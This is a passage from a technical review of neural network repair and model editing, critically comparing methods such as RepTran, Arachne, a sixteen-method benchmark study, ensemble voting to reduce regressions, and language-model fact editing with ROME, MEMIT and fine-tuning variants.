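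In the second test, NeuRecover's search gave the term for correctly classified images five times as much weight as in the first. This favoured NeuRecover, presumably by lowering its break rate. Retraining had no equivalent setting, so the experiment compares a method designed to avoid regressions with one that made no attempt to. Yan and colleagues had already proposed a training loss that penalises negative flips, which Tokui and colleagues mention but did not try.

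### RepTran on a vision transformer

Ishimoto and colleagues tested RepTran in 2026 on a much stronger model, a vision transformer with 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 86.3% on Tiny-ImageNet. They set up nine repair tasks on each dataset. Each task targeted either a confusion between two particular classes, all images wrongly assigned to one class, or all images of one class that the model failed to recognise. Every method worked on the same feed-forward module in the transformer's last block. The results are averages over the 18 tasks, with five runs of each.

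| Method | Weights changed | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 472 | 74.7% | 1.5% |
| Arachne | about 11 | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random selection | 472 | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| Random selection | 11 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

RepTran had the highest repair rate in all 18 tasks and also the highest break rate. RepTran took about 8 minutes on average and Arachne about 10, although RepTran had many more weights to adjust. In most runs, RepTran's search stopped early because it had found a good solution.

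Much of RepTran's lead over Arachne comes from the number of weights it changes. Ishimoto and colleagues tried a version of Arachne that selects as many weights as the user wants. They scored each method by the harmonic mean of its repair rate and the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct, where 1 is perfect. With 11 weights on CIFAR-100, RepTran scored 0.49 and the modified Arachne 0.26. With 472 weights, they scored 0.914 and 0.908, and with 944, the modified Arachne was slightly ahead. The results on Tiny-ImageNet followed the same pattern.

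The two methods reached these similar scores with mostly different weights. Typically, only 13% of the weights selected by either method were selected by both, so neither had probably found a unique set of faulty weights. Random weights worked badly, so the choice matters, but picking a few hundred weights that strongly influence the model's output on the failing images seems to be enough.

The harmonic mean is also a poor guide to side effects. With a repair rate of 75%, raising the break rate from 1.5% to 5% lowers the score only from 0.85 to 0.84. On CIFAR-100, that increase in the break rate means about 320 more broken images.

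### What the percentages mean in images

For the most frequent confusion between two CIFAR-100 classes, RepTran fixed 20 of the 21 target images in the test set, a repair rate of 95.2%. The model had classified about 9,100 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and RepTran broke about 80 of those, a break rate of 0.9%. It therefore broke about four images for every target it fixed. Arachne fixed 4 of the 21 targets and broke about 18 images, a similar ratio.

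This doesn't mean that RepTran lowered accuracy. The model made about 880 errors on the test set, and only 21 of them were targets. If the repair happened to correct some of the other 860 errors, neither the repair rate nor the break rate includes them. The full calculation is

$$\text{net change} = P_{\text{target}} + P_{\text{other}} - R$$

where $P_{\text{target}}$ is 20, R is about 80 and $P_{\text{other}}$, the number of other errors fixed, is missing. Accuracy stayed the same or rose if the repair fixed at least 60 or so of the other errors, which is 7% of them.

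That could well have happened, as it seems to have with Arachne's patches for cats labelled as dogs. In the NeuRecover experiment with VGG16 and cats, the tool fixed about 4% of the errors outside the target class, and retraining about 30%. So 7% is plausible, but we can't assume it for RepTran. A net accuracy figure would have settled the matter.

RepTran's highest break rate came on a Tiny-ImageNet task, where it fixed 91% of the targets but broke 5.7% of the correct images. If the test set has the usual 10,000 images, that is about 490 broken images, while no task had more than 42 targets. Ishimoto and colleagues consider the trade-off reasonable because no break rate was higher. For this task, the trade-off is reasonable only if RepTran also made many fixes that were not reported, or if the target errors are more than ten times as harmful as an average new error.

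Users can't easily tune RepTran to break fewer correct predictions. Ishimoto and colleagues varied α, the weight of fixes relative to regressions, from 1 to 10 and found no significant difference in repair or break rates. This is consistent with RepTran's fitness function, in which one fix outweighs about a hundred regressions even when α is 1. Values far below 1 might have a different effect.

### RepTran against fine-tuning

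Ishimoto and colleagues also compared RepTran with the three versions of PRoViT, the method by Nawas and colleagues. They had all three versions repair the same feed-forward module as RepTran instead of the last layer. The figures are average percentage changes relative to RepTran, so if RepTran's repair rate were 70%, +10% would mean a rate of 77%.

| Method | Repair rate | Break rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
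| Fine-tuning the module | +10% | +20% | −84% |
| Linear program | +1% | +22% | +90% |
| Fine-tuning, then linear program | +5% | −20% | +51% |

Fine-tuning fixed about 81% of the targets and broke about 1.8% of the images the model had classified correctly, compared with 74.7% and 1.5% for RepTran. The linear program did not finish within 30 minutes on five of the nine Tiny-ImageNet tasks, so its averages exclude those five.

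In experiments by Ishimoto and colleagues, fine-tuning fixed more of the unseen targets than RepTran in 15 of the 18 tasks and fewer in two. It also broke fewer images in ten tasks. Its average break rate is higher mainly because of two tasks, in which it broke about two and a half and three times as many images as RepTran. It took at least 97% less time in all but one task, finishing in seconds instead of minutes. The researchers say fine-tuning is fast because it overfits the repair set, but their results on new images give that criticism little support.

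Fine-tuning followed by the linear program had a higher average repair rate and a lower average break rate than RepTran. It typically took a few minutes longer, but this hardly matters for an occasional repair.

Another of their analyses seems to favour RepTran more strongly. They counted the images that only one of the three methods broke in all five runs. Fine-tuning with the linear program had 525 such images across all tasks, RepTran had 137 and the modified Arachne had 81. This is odd because fine-tuning had the lower average break rate, but the test itself may explain it. A random search is likely to break different images each time, and those don't count, whereas a more predictable method breaks the same ones in every run. RepTran and the modified Arachne also work in similar ways, so they may often break the same images, which don't count for either.

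These experiments don't test network-level repair on augmented data. The fine-tuning changed only one module of the transformer, although that module has about 4.7 million weights, 10,000 times as many as RepTran changed. It also used at most a few dozen images, without altered copies or the original training data. Fine-tuning all the weights this way could have been disastrous, as it was for Nawas and colleagues, who also left out the original data. To choose between RepTran and ordinary network-level repair, an engineer would need a comparison of RepTran with whole-network training on the failures, variants of them, and the original training data.

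## The 2026 comparison of sixteen repair methods

Most comparisons of repair methods come from researchers testing their own new tools. In a study posted in December 2025 and published at a software engineering conference in April 2026, You and five colleagues ran sixteen existing methods through the same tests without proposing a new one. One of the six researchers, Jianjun Zhao, had earlier co-written the papers on two of the methods, FSGMix and DeepRepair.

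### Sixteen methods on five networks

Of the 36 methods they found, You and colleagues dropped one as too old and 19 because they could not reproduce or adapt them. The six network-level methods left were Apricot, Editable Training, FSGMix, DeepRepair, HUDD and HybridRepair. The only two layer-level methods left were REASSURE and 3M-DNN, which uses verification software to search for minimal changes.

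The eight neuron-level methods were Arachne, CARE, NeuRecover, I-REPAIR, INNER, DISTRREP, GenMuNN and VERE. DISTRREP searches for a separate patch for each kind of error and merges the patches according to how dangerous the errors are. GenMuNN randomly changes suspicious weights, and VERE uses formal bounds on the network's output to choose and repair a neuron.

Every method started from the same five networks. The last column follows from the accuracy and the number of test images.

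| Data | Network | Layers | Classes | Accuracy before repair | Test images | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | LeNet5 | 8 | 10 | 97.90% | 5,000 | 105 |
| UTKFace (faces) | FaceNet | 11 | 2 | 90.33% | 1,976 | 191 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 42 | 10 | 86.22% | 5,000 | 689 |
| CIFAR10S (CIFAR-10 partly in greyscale) | ResNet18 | 69 | 10 | 65.54% | 10,000 | 3,446 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | DenseNet121 | 249 | 1,000 | 71.70% | 25,000 | 7,075 |

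You et al. split the original test data in half, using one half for repair and the other for the final test. They used separate validation data to pick the best version of each repaired network, and repeated every run three times. The repetitions show how much a method's results vary by chance, but not how they would change with a different starting network, because each dataset had only one.

Of the 80 combinations of sixteen methods and five datasets, 63 produced a usable network. Ten could not be run because the method did not support the network. REASSURE, for instance, needs three consecutive fully connected layers, and VERE could handle only the CIFAR-10 network. Two more failed while running. In the other five, which You and colleagues marked as "corrupted", the repair lowered accuracy by more than 10%.

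### The averages by family

| | Network level | Layer level | Neuron level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable combinations | 25 | 6 | 32 |
| Change in accuracy | +0.17% | −0.50% | −1.01% |
| Repair rate | 14.82% | 5.99% | 7.32% |
| Negative flip rate | 1.94% | 0.94% | 1.72% |

The accuracy changes are relative to the original accuracy, so a 1% gain on CIFAR10S is about two-thirds of a percentage point. The repair rates are shares of the failing inputs, although the printed formula divides by all inputs.

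On these averages, network-level repair fixes twice as many failures as neuron-level repair and is the only family that raises accuracy. It also breaks slightly more predictions that were correct before the repair.

Averaging the individual results across methods on each dataset, and then across datasets, reproduces the published accuracy and repair rates for the layer and neuron levels. The same calculation for the network level gives +0.30% for accuracy and 17.8% for repair rate, so the published averages for that level are too low.

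A bigger problem favors the network-level methods, because the averages leave out five corrupted runs that were all network-level. These were Editable Training on UTKFace, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Apricot and HybridRepair on ImageNet. If each counts as a 10% loss, the smallest that fits the definition, the network-level average falls from +0.30% to about −1.4%, below the neuron-level average.

Which figure is more useful depends on what happens after a bad repair. An engineer with a validation set would notice such a collapse and keep the old network. If the five runs count as no change, average accuracy still rises slightly. The repair rate drops, but no dataset lost more than half of its network-level runs, so the average can't fall below half of 17.8%, or 8.9%, which is still above the neuron level's 7.32%. Network-level repair therefore has the higher repair rate even when the missing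 runs are counted, but its advantage in accuracy depends on someone catching the failures.

Only three methods collapsed on any dataset. By contrast, FSGMix, DeepRepair and HUDD, which change the training data and then train in a fairly ordinary way, ran on all five datasets without collapsing. You et al. attribute the collapses of Apricot and Editable Training to more drastic changes: Apricot changes the weights, and Editable Training changes the training objective.

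### Larger differences within each family

The network-level and neuron-level averages for negative flips differ by only 0.22 percentage points. Individual methods differ far more:

| Method | Family | Datasets completed | Average negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable Training | network | 2 | 6.43% |
| I-REPAIR | neuron | 5 | 4.05% |
| INNER | neuron | 5 | 3.89% |
| Apricot | network | 4 | 2.25% |
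| FSGMix | network | 5 | 0.86% |
| Arachne | neuron | 5 | 0.61% |
| DeepRepair | network | 5 | 0.48% |
| VERE | neuron | 1 | 0.06% |
| GenMuNN | neuron | 5 | 0.00% |

The figure for Arachne comes from the individual results, but the paper's text gives 0.48%, the same as for DeepRepair. The table omits HybridRepair because one of its entries must be wrong. The paper lists its negative flip rate on CIFAR10S as 34.27%, which would have lowered accuracy to about 34%, yet it lists accuracy as 65.10%. The accuracy and repair rate together imply a negative flip rate of about 2.8%. The family average of 1.94% is too low to include the wrong entry, so the error seems limited to that one value.

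How strongly a method changes the weights predicts its regressions better than how many weights it may change. I-REPAIR and INNER train selected neurons by gradient, and they broke several times as many predictions as DeepRepair, which can change every weight in the network. The neuron-level average is also low partly because GenMuNN made no fixes on four of the five datasets and so broke no predictions there.

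On CIFAR10S, Editable Training fixed about 36% of the 3,446 errors, or roughly 1,250 images. It also broke about as many images that the network had classified correctly, nearly a fifth of them, so accuracy hardly changed. INNER did worse on the digits, where it fixed 23 of the 105 errors and broke about 89 correct answers. Apricot fixed about 78 of the 105 and broke about 20 correct answers.

Methods that fixed more errors usually also broke more correct predictions, as Ishimoto and colleagues also found in most of their pairwise comparisons on vision transformers. But Apricot's result on the digits shows that the number of predictions broken per error fixed can vary a lot between methods.

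You and colleagues also used t-tests to group methods that did not differ significantly. On repair rate, Apricot, Editable Training and HUDD came first, and I-REPAIR, INNER and HybridRepair came second. FSGMix and DeepRepair, the two methods that fine-tune on augmented images, came third, in the same group as Arachne, CARE and NeuRecover. FSGMix and DeepRepair also did not differ significantly from Arachne on negative flips.

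The study found no clear difference in fixes or regressions between Arachne, which edits a few weights, and the two methods that fine-tune on augmented data. The difference in overall accuracy was significant and favoured the augmentation methods, but it was small. FSGMix gained between 0.03% and 0.23% on each dataset, while Arachne typically lost a similar amount.

### Few repairs without a loss elsewhere

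You et al. counted how many of the 63 usable combinations fixed more than 5% of the failures without lowering accuracy. They reported 11, of which 10 were network-level, but their individual results contain 12, of which 11 were network-level. By either count, about four in five combinations failed this fairly undemanding test.

Seven of the 12 successes were on the digits dataset, where fixing six images is enough to pass. Even network-level repair therefore rarely succeeded on the other four datasets.

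FSGMix, GenMuNN and VERE were the only methods that never lowered accuracy. This is a minor achievement for GenMuNN, which mostly left the networks unchanged, and for VERE, which ran only on CIFAR-10 and fixed 0.53% of 689 errors there, about four images.

### What the setup favoured

The shared data splits remove one major source of unfairness, but several others remain. The repair rate covers every kind of error in the test set, although Arachne works better when the failures share a cause. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about targeted repair, which is the main reason to edit a few weights.

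The methods also had different amounts of data. Arachne, CARE, INNER, GenMuNN, Apricot and Editable Training need only the training set and the network. HUDD, HybridRepair, FSGMix, DeepRepair and I-REPAIR also use extra data, which came from the repair half of the original test set and therefore closely resembled the final test. HUDD's best result, a 5% relative gain in accuracy on CIFAR10S, may come as much from those extra images as from its way of choosing them. I-REPAIR lost a lot of accuracy on four datasets despite also having extra data.

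The choice of settings may also have affected the results. You and colleagues generally used each method's default settings, but they searched over a grid of settings when a retraining method had not been run on a dataset before. That is sensible, but a search-based method left at its defaults may have been less well tuned.

The comparison is weakest on layer-level repair. It omits PRDNN and APRNN, which did much better than REASSURE on unseen inputs in earlier tests. 3M-DNN repaired only one part of each network because its verification software was too slow to do more. The two layer-level methods tested have only six usable combinations between them, so they can't represent layer-level repair as a whole.

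Every task in the comparison was image classification, because all sixteen methods had been built for it. The results don't cover language models or vision transformers.

### Larger networks

You et al. conclude that repair works less well as networks become more complex. They cite Apricot, which fixed 74% of the errors on the digits but only 2.6% on CIFAR10S, and wrecked the ImageNet network. Arachne's repair rate fell from 12.7% on the digits to 0.34% on ImageNet, or about 24 of 7,075 errors.

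But the decline is uneven. FSGMix fixed almost nothing on CIFAR-10, where it broke about 0.01% of the images and gained 0.03% in accuracy. On the much larger ImageNet network, it broke 3.5% of all test images and still gained slightly in accuracy, so it must have fixed about 13% of the errors. Editable Training did well on CIFAR10S, where Apricot did badly.

The design can't show that network size is the cause, because each dataset had only one network and the larger networks also had different images and error rates. You and colleagues used a pretrained network for ImageNet but trained the other four from scratch. To isolate the effect of size, they would have had to repair small and large networks on the same data.

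Their advice for large models is still reasonable, because FSGMix, DeepRepair and HUDD fixed more errors on ImageNet than the search-based neuron-level methods did, without lowering accuracy.

### Robustness

To measure robustness, You and colleagues added small, deliberately misleading changes to the test images and recorded the attack success rate, the share of attacks that turned a right answer into a wrong one. Their printed formula divides by the number of all test images, but they must have divided by the number of correct answers. An attack can only spoil a right answer, so a rate calculated over all test images couldn't exceed the accuracy. After Apricot's repair on CIFAR10S, the attack success rate was 76.2% and the accuracy was 65.1%.

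Before repair, about four in five attacks on the digit network succeeded. Apricot cut this to 23% and Editable Training to 16%. (The paper's text gives Apricot's robustness improvement here as 73.97%, but that is its repair rate. The improvement was 69.87%.) After INNER's repair, 99.7% of attacks succeeded, although the network still classified more than 96% of ordinary digits correctly.

You et al. recommend Apricot and Editable Training where robustness matters, as in driving or aviation, but the evidence is weaker than the recommendation suggests. Apricot made the attacks more successful on UTKFace and CIFAR10S. Editable Training never reduced robustness, but it produced a usable network on only two of the five datasets.

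HUDD, which had some of the best accuracy results, reduced robustness every time. You et al. suspect that it overfits to a limited number of failing samples. Network-level methods therefore include both the best and the worst for robustness. None of these tests covers fog or sensor noise, which a driving system encounters more often than attacks.

### Fairness

Two of the datasets have a sensitive attribute: race in UTKFace, and colour versus greyscale in CIFAR10S. You et al. measured the gap between groups in the network's confidence in a given answer, once for cases where that answer was right and once for cases where it was wrong, and averaged the two gaps. An average of zero means equal treatment.

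INNER gave the largest improvements. It narrowed the gap by 34% on UTKFace, from about 0.020 to 0.013, and by 8% on CIFAR10S, from about 0.319 to 0.293. The absolute reduction was larger on CIFAR10S, where the gap was much wider to begin with.

On UTKFace, Apricot narrowed the gap by 31% and DeepRepair by 14%, while FSGMix widened it by 14%. The starting gap was so small that a 14% change is only about 0.003, and DeepRepair's results varied by that much between repetitions. 3M-DNN did the most harm, widening a gap by 44%. You et al. think this is because it concentrates on particular inputs, mostly from certain classes.

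All the neuron-level methods tested on CIFAR10S preserved fairness there, but one artificial dataset is not enough to support the claim that neuron-level methods are safer. The paper also advises against DISTRREP for fairness-sensitive tasks like UTKFace, but it has no result to support this because it never tested DISTRREP on UTKFace.

### Running time

| Method | Family | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
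|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot | network | 14 hours | 227 hours | corrupted |
| DeepRepair | network | 1.2 hours | 4.4 hours | 35 hours |
| HUDD | network | 1 minute | 6.8 hours | 12 hours |
| FSGMix | network | 9 minutes | 13 minutes | 26 hours |
| Arachne | neuron | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 7.7 hours |
| I-REPAIR | neuron | 17 minutes | 36 minutes | 145 hours |
| INNER | neuron | 35 seconds | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |

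Editing fewer weights did not reliably save time. FSGMix repaired the CIFAR-10 network faster than Arachne, and I-REPAIR needed six days on ImageNet. Apricot is slow because it trains 20 extra networks to guide its changes. Editable Training on CIFAR10S was the slowest run, at 323 hours. 3M-DNN finished in under a minute wherever it ran, but it repaired only a small part of each network and fixed little.

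### Letting the old network vote

Since no method avoided every side effect, You and colleagues tested five ways of combining the original network's outputs with those of the repaired one.

Soft voting averages the two networks' confidence in each class and picks the class with the highest average. Hard voting takes the majority answer and breaks ties in favor of the more confident network. With only two networks, every disagreement is a tie, so hard voting always gives the more confident network's answer.

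However, averaging the predictions of the old and new networks can give too much weight to one that is confident but wrong. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Lightweight Approaches to DNN Regression Error Reduction*, compare this to a conference chair who averages the scores of a conceited junior reviewer and a modest senior one. Suppose the old network is 95% sure that a cat is a dog, and the new one is 80% sure that it is a cat. The average for "dog" is (0.95 + 0.20)/2 = 0.575, so the combined prediction repeats the old mistake.

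Their remedy is temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw class scores z by a number T before turning them into probabilities:

$$p^{(T)} = \text{softmax}(z/T)$$

A T above 1 makes the network less confident without changing its top answer. With T = 3, the old network's confidence in "dog" drops from 0.95 to 0.73. The average is then 0.46 for "dog" and 0.54 for "cat", which keeps the correction. Li and colleagues choose the T that makes the old network's probabilities match the new network's most closely on a small set of images. The method as they describe it needs only unlabelled images, although You and colleagues say that it requires labels. In one test, five images were enough.

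The other two remedies need no data. One adds random noise to the input, and the other switches off random neurons (dropout). Both measure how much each network's probabilities change and give less weight to the less stable network.

Li and colleagues tested these methods on six upgrades from a weaker classifier to a stronger one. On a digit task, plain averaging cut regressions from 3.59% to 0.42% of the test images, but accuracy fell from 84.8% to 72.0%. Temperature scaling cut regressions to 1.72% and raised accuracy to 85.7%. Across the six upgrades, temperature scaling removed 48% of regressions on average with no loss of accuracy. The noise method removed 33% and the dropout method 29%, with accuracy losses of at most 1.8%.

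A repaired network, by contrast, is usually about as accurate as the original. Li and colleagues expect T to be close to 1 in such cases, which makes the method nearly the same as plain averaging. They checked this with two CIFAR-100 classifiers whose accuracies were 76.8% and 78.4%. Both methods removed about 70% of the regressions, and the pairs reached over 80% accuracy. Those two networks had different architectures and presumably made different mistakes. A repaired network shares most of its mistakes with the original, so combining the two should help less.

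You and colleagues applied the five remedies to one repaired network per dataset and report similar trends in all of them. They describe one case in detail, Apricot's repair of the face classifier. Negative flips, the fairness gap and the attack success rate all fell, and accuracy stayed fairly high. They don't discuss what happened to the repair rate. This omission is important because the old network votes for its mistakes as well as its correct answers, and wherever it was confidently wrong, the vote can undo the repair.

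Voting can also miss regressions in which the repaired network makes a new mistake with high confidence. *ELODI* (2022) reports that many regressions after model updates are of this kind. Running two networks also takes about twice as much computation per input as running one, even if they run in parallel and return the answer just as fast. *ELODI* proposes a way to train a single network to have the low regression rate of a group.

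Engineers can also combine training that reduces regressions with voting afterwards. *Mitigating regression faults induced by feature evolution in deep learning systems* (2025) does this for models that have received new input features. Hanmo You, who led the sixteen-method comparison, wrote it with three of the same co-authors. Their training method, FeaProtect, outperformed other training-time methods by 51% to 56% at reducing regressions, and adding post-processing reduced them further. Nobody has yet shown the same for a repaired network, where the training step would have to preserve the old correct answers without bringing back the old errors.

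## Correcting facts in language models: weight edits against fine-tuning

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and it answers factual questions using what its weights retain from the training data. Some answers are wrong from the start, and others, such as the name of a country's president, go out of date. Model editing means changing one such answer while leaving the rest intact.

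### How ROME writes a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME splits a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "The Space Needle", "is located in the city of" and "Seattle". It then changes one weight matrix W, the second matrix of a feed-forward layer. ROME treats the input to W, a list of neuron values, as a key k that identifies the subject. The output Wk is the value v stored under that key, which carries information about the subject.

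To make the model answer that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME first computes a new key and value. The key k\* is the list of neuron values at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the name. ROME uses gradient descent to find the value v\*, an output of the layer that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was.

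No weight has changed so far. ROME now looks for a new matrix Ŵ that returns v\* for k\* and disturbs the stored pairs as little as possible. With the stored keys and values as the columns of K and V, the problem and its solution are

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K - V\| \ \text{ subject to } \ \hat W k_* = v_*, \qquad \hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

$$C = KK^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

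Λ is the difference between the desired and current values, scaled so that the new key returns exactly v\*. Multiplying a column by a row gives a rank-one matrix, which is where the method gets its name. C describes which patterns of neuron values are common among the stored keys, and Meng's team estimate it from Wikipedia text.

The formula also gives the side effect on any other key k:

$$\hat W k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\cdot\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

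The edit also shifts the output for every other subject in the same direction, by a share that depends on how much that subject's key overlaps with k\*. Suppose keys have only two numbers, and the matrix already stores a hundred keys (1, 0) and one key (0, 1). The new key is (1, 1). Then C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and the output shifts by 1% of the full change for each common key and by 99% for the rare key. Without C, the output would shift by 50% for all of them. ROME thus protects common keys at the expense of rare ones, much as replay does, but it uses statistics about old inputs instead of the inputs themselves.

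ROME's rank-one change usually alters nearly every number in the matrix, so it is weight editing only in the broad sense, not an edit to single neurons. Each edit also works in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

### MEMIT and thousands of facts

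MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes many facts at once. It drops the demand that every new key return exactly the right value, and minimises the squared errors on old and new pairs together. The change to the matrix is

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

K₁ holds the new keys, and R holds the gaps between their target and current values. C₀ is the average pattern of old keys multiplied by λ, a number, typically 15,000, that sets how heavily old knowledge counts. In the toy example, with C₀ equal to C, MEMIT would move the new key's value only halfway to its target, because moving it further would add more error on the old keys than it removed on the new one.

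MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. The edit to layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap between the current and target hidden states at layer 8, the edit to layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on. MEMIT recomputes the keys after each edit.

### Three tests

Papers on model editing usually report three scores. Success (also called efficacy or reliability) is the share of edited prompts that produce the new answer. The paraphrase score, or generalisation, is the same share for reworded prompts. Locality, or specificity, measures whether other questions keep their old answers. In one example from the ROME paper, the edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. A rival method also turned Robert Millikan, another physicist, into a medical scientist, but ROME did not.

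The success score is measured on the repair set, so values near 100% are little evidence that the repair generalizes. The paraphrase score is closer to a repair rate on fresh inputs, and the loss of locality is roughly a break rate.

An edit's measured success depends heavily on how it is scored. Meng's team built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to which models assign low probability, so that no model could pass on what it had learned before the edit. On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would write something else. The other common dataset, zsRE, uses questions and answers. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited facts in that format and then tested them with unfinished sentences, such as "The architect of Villa Kampen is". The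 model failed in about 70% of the cases where the edit had worked as a question.

### Fine-tuning gets the same kind of data

Fine-tuning was a weak baseline in the first ROME experiments. Meng and colleagues trained one layer of GPT-J on a single statement until the model learned it. Success was 100% and the paraphrase score was 96.6%, but locality fell from 83.0% to 10.3%. Limiting how far each weight could move brought locality back up to 78.6% but cut the paraphrase score to 47.9%. ROME scored 99.1% on paraphrases and 78.9% on locality.

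But ROME used more data than fine-tuning, which trained on one sentence. ROME processed the subject after many random texts, and its matrix C summarised a large sample of old inputs.

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, supplied the missing data. For each of 10,000 edits, they added 15 copies with random text before the prompt and 20 unrelated facts that were to stay the same, which made 360,000 training examples. The copies correspond to augmented images, and the unrelated facts correspond to replay. They also computed the loss only on the answer, not on the prompt. To reduce computation, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. The table shows CounterFact scores in percent. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other three.

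| 10,000 edits to GPT-J | Success | Paraphrase | Locality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the edits alone | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 52.8 |
| … with loss on the answer only | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 | 54.3 |
| … and copies with random text | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 | 63.7 |
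| … and unrelated facts | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 | 86.5 |

The copies produced most of the gain on paraphrases, and the unrelated facts produced nearly all of the gain in locality. Ordinary fine-tuning matched MEMIT when it used both.

The three scores don't show that the model's writing had become very repetitive. A measure of its variety fell from 622 to 352, whereas MEMIT kept it at 620. The replayed examples were all short factual statements, so they protected little besides answers to short factual prompts. When Gangadhar and Stratos based a tenth of the training loss on ordinary Wikipedia text, the measure recovered to 609 and the combined score dropped only to 84.8. They didn't test whether the model kept its other abilities.

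Gangadhar and Stratos also trained all the weights of a smaller model, GPT-2 XL, which is full network-level repair. Full fine-tuning scored 86.9, against 85.4 with LoRA and 71.5 for MEMIT. On GPT-J, training only layers 3 to 5 scored 91.1, against 86.5 for LoRA across all layers. They credit the choice of layers, but this run also didn't use LoRA, which may explain part of the gain. For single edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME still scored higher than fine-tuning on CounterFact, at 89.2 against 83.1.

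### Training one edit at a time

In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found a simpler reason for many of the poor results. The fine-tuning baselines they examined worked depth-first, training on each edit until the model had memorised it, then moving to the next without ever returning. Ordinary training works breadth-first, covering all the edits in every epoch and computing each update from a batch of them. Depth-first training makes the model more likely to forget the early edits (catastrophic forgetting), which breadth-first training counters by revisiting every edit in each epoch.

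Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and tracked them in five groups of 200. After depth-first training, the model got 96% of the last group right but only 51% of the first. After breadth-first training, it got 97% to 99% of each group right. On Mistral-7B, another open model, switching from depth-first to breadth-first training raised the success rate from 41% to 100%.

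The MEMIT paper had hinted at this. On 10,000 zsRE edits, plain fine-tuning beat ROME by a wide margin, and Meng and colleagues suggested this was because fine-tuning handled all the edits at once.

Even with the new order, one common baseline, FT-L, stayed near zero because it trains only on the last token of the answer. Yang's team found that editing also harmed Llama's other abilities. Its average score on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, open questions, sentiment, translation and school mathematics, fell from 57.3 to 28.3 after depth-first training and to 39.3 after breadth-first training with one edit per step. Larger batches recovered more, probably because averaging over many edits cancels out some of the erratic movement.

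### LocFT-BF

To limit the damage further, Yang and colleagues looked for the best part of the network to train. In Llama they tried 160 places, five in each of 32 layers. Training almost any of them gave near-perfect success. Training early layers worked best on paraphrases, while training later layers better preserved general abilities. The resulting method, LocFT-BF, trains one feed-forward matrix in Llama and in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and one whole layer in Mistral.

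LocFT-BF therefore shares features with both families of repair. Like network-level repair, it trains by ordinary gradient descent on a dataset, but it updates only a chosen part of the model and freezes the rest. In Llama, that part has about 59 million weights, less than 1% of the model. The choice of part depends on the model, not on the fact being corrected.

The table compares it with other methods after 3,000 zsRE edits. Each cell gives success, paraphrase score and average general ability. AlphaEdit is related to MEMIT but restricts weight changes to directions the old keys hardly use. RLEdit trains a second network to predict the weight changes, and UltraEdit computes them with simple linear algebra. The last two rows come from a second implementation of the training code.

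| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – / – / 57 | – / – / 45 | – / – / 59 |
| MEMIT | 26 / 23 / 26 | 24 / 20 / 18 | 40 / 32 / 48 |
| AlphaEdit | 65 / 41 / 55 | 3 / 3 / 15 | 3 / 2 / 16 |
| RLEdit | 67 / 59 / 57 | 26 / 20 / 21 | 55 / 48 / 61 |
| UltraEdit | 35 / 23 / 56 | 40 / 23 / 44 | 40 / 20 / 59 |
| LocFT-BF | 99 / 76 / 57 | 99 / 50 / 43 | 99 / 74 / 59 |
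| LocFT-BF, second code | 95 / 79 / 56 | 95 / 71 / 41 | 99 / 76 / 61 |
| All weights, second code | 98 / 88 / 40 | 96 / 87 / 16 | 99 / 85 / 59 |

These success rates come from a stricter test than those on CounterFact, because the model had to write out the answer. Over three datasets and three models, LocFT-BF's average success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of the next best method. Its weakest result was a paraphrase score of 12% for Qwen on CounterFact, which rewords prompts by putting irrelevant text before them. Adding five copies of each edit with random text in front raised this score to 45%, so augmentation helped here as well.

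In the largest test, a Qwen model with 72 billion weights received 100,000 edits. The edits succeeded 99.8% of the time, and the model's average ability score fell from 64.8 to 62.5. After the edits, the model answered 57.6% of reworded questions correctly.

Yang and colleagues used zsRE edits and three of the five ability benchmarks to choose which parts of the model to train, which gives LocFT-BF an advantage in the table. The advantage seems small, since training the same parts also gave 98% success on 930 medical facts.

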